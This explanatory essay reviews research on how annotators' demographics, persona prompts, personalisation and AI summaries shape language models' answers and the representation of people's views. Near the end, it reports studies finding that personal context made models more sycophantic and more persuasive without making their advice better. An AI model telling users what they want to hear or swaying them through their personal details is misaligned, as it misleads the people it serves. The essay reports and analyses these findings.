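They then divided the data in two ways. In the first, the test used new texts but the same annotators as in training. Attributes improved the predictions on all five tasks, which could mean that the model had learned how groups differ. But the ID improved them much more, and adding attributes to the ID made almost no difference.

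The second tested the model on annotators who were absent from training. Their IDs were useless because the model had never seen them. Adding the annotators' attributes barely improved predictions over the text alone, though it should have helped if the model had learned how groups such as older women tend to rate.

This is because a full set of attributes often identifies one person. In the offensiveness data, 17 annotators were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was an Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree. For the second description, the model can memorise how that man rates. Orlikowski and colleagues checked this by comparing annotators with unique combinations of attributes to those with common ones. The gains came mainly from the unique combinations, with no consistent improvement for the common ones.

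They also mention that people with rare combinations may have had unusual experiences that shape their ratings. That may be true, but a model with data from only one such person cannot separate the effect of the combination from that person's habits.

The result is stronger evidence against large, simple group patterns than against small ones. For offensiveness, the model trained on 183 annotators, perhaps two dozen of them Black, so there were few people from whom it could learn which differences belonged to the group. Training with annotator IDs also brought models closer to the actual spread of ratings on texts that people disagreed about, while group descriptions did less to preserve that disagreement. This matters for pluralistic alignment.

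### How a real gap can be useless for prediction

These findings seem to conflict with POPQUORN's gap of 0.29 points between Black and White annotators, but the two are compatible. If a share *p* of annotators belongs to one group and the rest to another, a gap of *d* points between the groups' averages adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance of the ratings. With groups of 13% and 87%, this is

0.13 × 0.87 × 0.29² ≈ 0.0095.

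If people's ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of about one point, the gap explains just under 1% of their variance. Knowing an annotator's race would reduce the typical prediction error by about 0.5%, so a model that must choose a whole number from 1 to 5 would rarely change its answer.

Individual rating habits account for much more variance than the racial gap does. In Maurer and colleagues' regression, the difference between Black and Asian annotators had a standard error of 0.16. With about 35 and 20 people in the two groups, that implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.57 points in annotators' personal averages, because 0.57 × √(1/35 + 1/20) ≈ 0.16. The variance is therefore about 0.3, some thirty times the contribution of the racial gap. This is why an annotator's ID helps so much more than a demographic description.

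A developer who wants to predict what one user will find offensive should therefore collect examples of that user's judgments. But small gaps between groups still matter when checking whether a moderation system treats groups fairly, because they can shift decisions against the same group across millions of comments even if they barely affect individual predictions.

### Personas and factual questions

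Many guides to using chatbots recommend a different kind of role, such as "You are a lawyer", in the hope of getting better answers. Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2023) tested this in *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?* They used multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, which have right and wrong answers, unlike questions about how offensive a text is.

The final version of the study covers 162 personas, 2,410 questions and four families of open models: FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The personas include 112 occupations and AI roles as well as family members, friends and colleagues. Some prompts assigned the persona to the model, and others assigned it to the person the model was talking to. Most personas made no significant difference to accuracy compared with a prompt containing no persona, and some lowered it. Matching the persona to the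 subject, such as using a lawyer for law questions, raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over a mismatched persona.

For any given question, at least one persona often led to the right answer. Zheng and colleagues tried to predict which one, for instance by choosing the persona most similar to the question or by training a classifier. Most methods were barely better than picking a persona at random, and for Qwen they were worse. One classifier identified a question's subject correctly 78% of the time, but the personas it chose did not reliably help.

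Choosing the best persona after seeing the answers does produce a large gain, which Zheng and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what selection could achieve. That limit is probably far too high. Ten independent random guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer 94% of the time. A model's answers under 162 personas are far from independent, but whenever small changes in wording make it switch answers, at least one persona is likely to be right by luck.

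The first version of the study, released in November 2023, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, reporting that adding a role raised accuracy by at least 20% and that interpersonal roles such as "friend" helped consistently. It used FLAN-T5, Llama 2 7B and OPT-IML, which had only 1.3 billion parameters. For the final version, the researchers kept FLAN-T5, replaced the other two with newer and often much larger models, and dropped prompts such as "You are talking to your mother".

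The control prompt may have changed too. The first version describes it as the question alone. In the final version, the control and persona prompts both include an instruction to reply with an option number, so any difference must come from the persona. A small, older model may answer a bare multiple-choice question badly because it fails to infer the expected answer format, and almost any added context could help. This would explain why the gains disappeared with better models and a matched control, but the researchers changed several things at once, so comparing the two versions cannot confirm it.

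Pei told The Markup in January 2024 that the team had expected engineer roles to answer engineering questions better than other roles did, but the first version already showed that they did not.

Later studies mostly support the revised conclusion. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions, while personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler, often reduced it. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people had expected personas to help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today".

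Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reported somewhat more favourable results for expert personas in *Principled Personas*, which tested nine models on 27 tasks. The expert persona improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. But irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, could lower accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. That figure is a worst case, since the researchers scored each model on whichever detail lowered its accuracy most.

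All of these tests predate the leading models of late 2026. The most recent, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (March 2026), measures knowledge separately from other qualities of an answer. Every version of an expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, and the shortest lowered it least. But long personas improved scores in five of eight categories of open-ended tasks, including writing and extracting information from a text. A "Safety Monitor" persona made models refuse more harmful requests. Refusals rose most, by 17.7%, on a benchmark of attempts to bypass the models' safeguards.

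## Whose values feedback data records, and how AI represents people's opinions

Pei and Jurgens conclude the POPQUORN paper by arguing that the choice of annotators determines whose judgments a model learns, because labels vary with the annotator's background and models learn from labels. They think this choice matters more as companies use human judgments to align language models with people's values.

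The argument is straightforward for a classifier trained directly on offensiveness ratings, but it needs more support for a chatbot. POPQUORN contains no ratings of AI answers, and Pei and Jurgens did not train models on different groups' labels to test whether the models would behave differently.

### From annotators' choices to a model's answers

POPQUORN's regressions estimate a constant difference between groups, which disappears when annotators choose the better of two answers. If one group rates every text 0.29 points more offensive than another does, both still pick the same answer as less offensive. Group differences can affect a chatbot through pairwise choices only if the groups rank the answers differently, for example if one group found a joke worse than a curt refusal and another found the refusal worse.

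Where groups do rank answers differently, training can magnify the difference. Suppose a share *p* of annotators prefers answer A to answer B. A typical reward model uses the same choice model that Pei and Jurgens used to rank questions by intimacy, so it scores A higher than B by ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Training then maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, write the strength of this penalty as τ. If the original model gave both answers equally often, the odds that the fully trained model gives A are

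(*p* / (1 − *p*))<sup>1/τ</sup>.

With a weak penalty of τ = 0.1, if one pool of annotators prefers A 60% of the time, the model gives A 98% of the time. If another pool prefers A 45% of the time, the model gives A 12% of the time. On closely divided questions, then, the choice of annotators can matter even more than Pei and Jurgens suggest. The choice matters little when groups differ only in the size of their majority: if 90% of one group and 80% of another prefer A, the model will almost always give A whichever group the developer asks.

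The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains ratings of AI answers, which POPQUORN lacks. It links the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to details about each person. Researchers can use it to find where people of different backgrounds prefer different answers. To learn how much these differences affect a finished chatbot, they would need to train copies of one model on different groups' feedback and keep everything else the same.

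Comparisons of existing models with national surveys are weaker evidence of annotators' influence. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, cite research showing that models' values are closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They connect this to annotators, who are disproportionately from rich Western democracies. Annotators may well contribute, but a base model trained mostly on English text could show the same pattern before anyone rates its answers.

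Developers also set values in written documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. A developer can train a model on such a document or tell annotators to apply it. Annotators who follow detailed instructions record the developer's values as well as their own, so changing the annotators but keeping the instructions might change less than POPQUORN's argument implies.

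### What AI summaries leave out

Developers and governments can also use language models to summarise many people's opinions, but a summary, like an average, can leave out a minority's view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which Pei wrote with Shenzhe Zhu, Shu Yang, Michiel Bakker and Alex Pentland, tests this with a dataset called DeliberationBank. For each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, 300 people in the US gave a written opinion. Five models produced 750 summaries, each based on a sample of these opinions.

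Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries. Each person wrote an opinion on the question, then rated one summary and compared it with another. They judged how well it represented their opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy.

General-purpose language models were poor substitutes for these judges. When Zhu and colleagues had them score the same opinions and summaries, their scores never correlated with people's above 0.4 on any of the four qualities. No model could reach 1, since each human score comes from one person and partly reflects that person's rating habits. But a much smaller model that the researchers trained on 3,600 of the human judgments averaged about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

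Zhu and colleagues used their small model to score summaries from 18 language models. Overall scores ranged only from 0.550 to 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. One definition of a minority covered people who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and the other covered opinions that a statistical method flagged as unusual compared with others on the same side or theme. The table shows how much lower the minority opinions scored on representation.

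| Minority | Tariffs | AI and people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought they were in a minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Opinions flagged as unusual | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

The 0-to-1 scale covers eight points of the original ratings, so a difference of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, and a difference of 0.02 is less than 0.2 of a point. The largest gap is about as big as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. Group size alone doesn't explain the gaps, because randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

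The two definitions pick out groups that overlap by less than 10%. One person who felt in the minority wrote that they were unsure whether tariffs would help, as many others had. Another described using AI to ferment kombucha, a very unusual answer, but did not feel in the minority. Zhu and colleagues suggest that summaries pass over people in the first group because they write less confidently, and favour more common points over those of the second group. These explanations come from reading examples. Rewriting the hesitant opinions in a confident tone and summarising them again would test the first explanation.

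Many readers would take "minority" to mean the smaller side in a dispute, which neither definition captures. The statistical method looked for unusual opinions within each side of the tariff question, so it flagged unusual supporters as well as unusual opponents. The small model produced all the scores behind these gaps. If it tends to score hesitant or odd opinions low whatever the summary contains, that alone would create a gap, and the comparison with random groups would not reveal it. Asking the people who wrote those opinions to rate the summaries would show whether this happened.

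### How many viewpoints one answer covers

An answer to a political question can also omit people's views, even when nobody has asked for a summary. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, a team that includes Taylor Sorensen, Pei and Michiel Bakker, measured how many views an answer covers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable. For a question *x*, the coverage of an answer is

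(number of viewpoints the answer represents) / (number of viewpoints in the window).

A model's score is its average coverage over all questions. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints, so an answer that represents two of them scores 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by its popularity. If 61% of people hold one of those two views and 5% hold the other, the answer scores 0.66.

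To find the viewpoints, the researchers recruited 1,208 people who resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, 45 of which came from PRISM, and rated how well eight models' answers represented their perspective. They also voted on statements that other participants had written. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group holding it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

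| | All viewpoints count equally | Weighted by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Covering one viewpoint per question (the largest, for the weighted score) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covering every viewpoint that at least one model covered | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The models covered more than one viewpoint on a typical question, but seven of the eight did worse on the weighted score than an imaginary model that always satisfied only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may disagree more about whether an answer represents them.

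Small samples probably contribute too. About 60 people answered each question, and a score of 0.17 for covering one viewpoint implies about six viewpoints per question. About half the people were in the largest group, which leaves roughly six in each of the others. An average over six people varies much more than an average over thirty, so a small group can pass the threshold of 4 by luck. Luck also raises the scores in the bottom row of the table, where each viewpoint has eight chances to pass.

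DeepSeek V3 scored highest overall, but the ranking depended on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the 15 political questions and last on the PRISM questions under the weighted score, so the benchmark is weak evidence that any one model is the most pluralistic.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict people's ratings, which would make the benchmark much cheaper to run. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. However, each test replaced only one model's human ratings with predictions and kept the human scores for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. Any ranking is fragile because the human scores are close together, but developers still should not use the automated version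 to choose between models yet.

Training can improve a model's coverage of different viewpoints. Fu and colleagues rewarded small models for including more of a set of reference viewpoints and for avoiding repetition. On their main test, this raised the coverage score of a model with three billion parameters from 16.6 to 46.7. Asking the model for several perspectives without this training raised it only to 27.2. This shows that a reward doesn't have to favour a single view. But another model wrote the reference viewpoints and people reviewed them, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the reward comes from different groups of people.

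### Balanced pools, individuals and context that users control

Pei's proposed remedies have moved from groups towards individuals. The balanced annotator pool proposed in 2023 gives a developer labels from several groups before training, but averaging those labels lets the majority dominate again. Pei's 2025 work with Matthias Orlikowski and others pointed instead to individuals' own ratings. A system that learns from these can serve someone whose views are unusual for their group, but it needs data about each person, and most users never label anything for a developer.

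Some users try to correct a chatbot in conversation instead. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (Fan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which Pei co-wrote, studied people who use AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. The team analysed 77 social media posts about discriminatory statements by companions and interviewed 20 experienced users. They identified six types of discriminatory statement and seven ways in which users tried to change the companion's behaviour, such as gentle persuasion and expressing anger. A study of this kind can show what users try, but not how often it works. Correcting chatbots in conversation also leaves the work to the people whom the statements offend.

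A more systematic approach is to let people write down their preferences once and share them with any AI system they use. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South et al., 2025) proposes a standard for this called the Human Context Protocol. Pei wrote the paper with Anand Shah, Tobin South, Talfan Evans, Hannah Rose Kirk, Andrew Trask, Glen Weyl and Michiel Bakker. They published a later version, *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, as a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

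Today companies mostly infer what people want from their behaviour and keep the results. Under the protocol, users would state their preferences in ordinary language, choose what each service can see and withdraw access later. The best argument for the protocol is that people could inspect and correct what a system assumes about them, which an annotator's demographic profile never allows. They could also change provider without starting again, which would make it harder for companies to hold on to them.

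Privacy is the most obvious objection, since one store would hold information now scattered across many companies. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a March workshop on the protocol, calls security and privacy the biggest concerns. It proposes a control layer that gives each service only the details it needs and logs every access. A pupil who changes maths apps, for example, could share only a record of maths skills. The report also recommends processing sensitive data on the user's own device where possible. These measures limit what a service receives, but withdrawing access cannot erase what the service has already copied, so users would still depend on laws against reusing the data.

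Even with perfect privacy, a system that has access to a user's views may just repeat them back. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints when they had information about the user's beliefs. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* found that, across 13 models, user profiles and stored memories narrowed the range of preferences that answers catered to and increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

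Personal context can also make a model more persuasive without making its answers better. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked stocks of similar merit with advice from an AI. When the advice referred to their circumstances, they moved their rankings further towards the AI's recommendation, although they did not rate the advice as more correct or trustworthy. Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026) describes a study of 550 real conversations and about 19,000 human judgments. People rated personalised answers no better than generic ones, while language models judging the personalised answers rated them highly. The models also treated two to three times too many personal details as relevant.

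The protocol's limits on sharing would help with irrelevant details but do less to reduce sycophancy, because a user's politics may well seem relevant to a political question. Users could store a request for opposing arguments, but that would help only those who want to hear them.

### Public deliberation with AI

In the other position paper of 2026, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland argue that AI should help people discuss their views with one another. They say that people who deliberate learn more about an issue, take more moderate positions and accept decisions they dislike more readily. But citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members, and much of the cost comes from the people who run them. AI could moderate the discussion, organise thousands of comments and prompt participants to reflect, at little extra cost per person.

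Enríquez and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from experiments in which AI did not argue for a position. In a 2025 study by Enríquez, a model asked people to give reasons for their views and provided no new information. Their positions became less extreme, and they felt no less in control. In another experiment, a model suggested politer wording to people discussing politics with opponents, which improved the conversations without changing the participants' views on policy. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that such results show only that the parts can work in carefully designed settings.

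The main objection comes from Pei's own research, which found that the summaries in DeliberationBank represented minority opinions less well. Enríquez and colleagues cite that study as a warning. They also cite it as evidence that the order of the opinions affects a summary, but the study's test found no meaningful effect of order.

Enríquez and colleagues propose that AI should find agreement among statements people have written rather than write the consensus itself. Participants can then check the result against real statements, which protects against invented agreement but does not guarantee a place for minority views. A system that promotes statements with support across groups will tend to rank demands from only one small group near the bottom. Enríquez and colleagues also want participants to be able to flag misrepresentation, which would help if organisers had to respond.

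They also worry that people will let AI form their opinions for them, since messages written by language models can change political attitudes as effectively as messages written by people. They recommend making AI help optional, offering several suggestions at a time, and having people approve anything the AI writes.

Critics of AI in politics argue that it builds in its creators' values and can flood a debate with artificial opinions. Enríquez and colleagues reply that the real choice is between AI designed for good deliberation and AI designed to hold people's attention. That leaves out well-designed platforms with human moderators and little or no AI, which they discuss elsewhere in the paper. They accept that such platforms work at modest scale, so the case for AI depends on whether it can include many more people without losing quality.

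All three authors worked on Deliberation.io, an open-source platform that applies some of these ideas. It limits how much each person can contribute and turns off direct replies, which often lead to personal attacks. Users must verify their identity but can post under a pseudonym. Communities can choose which AI components to use and inspect how they work.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited a representative sample before running their study on Deliberation.io. If a city opened the platform to everyone, it would hear only from people who chose to take part, and limiting how much each person posts would not make that group representative.
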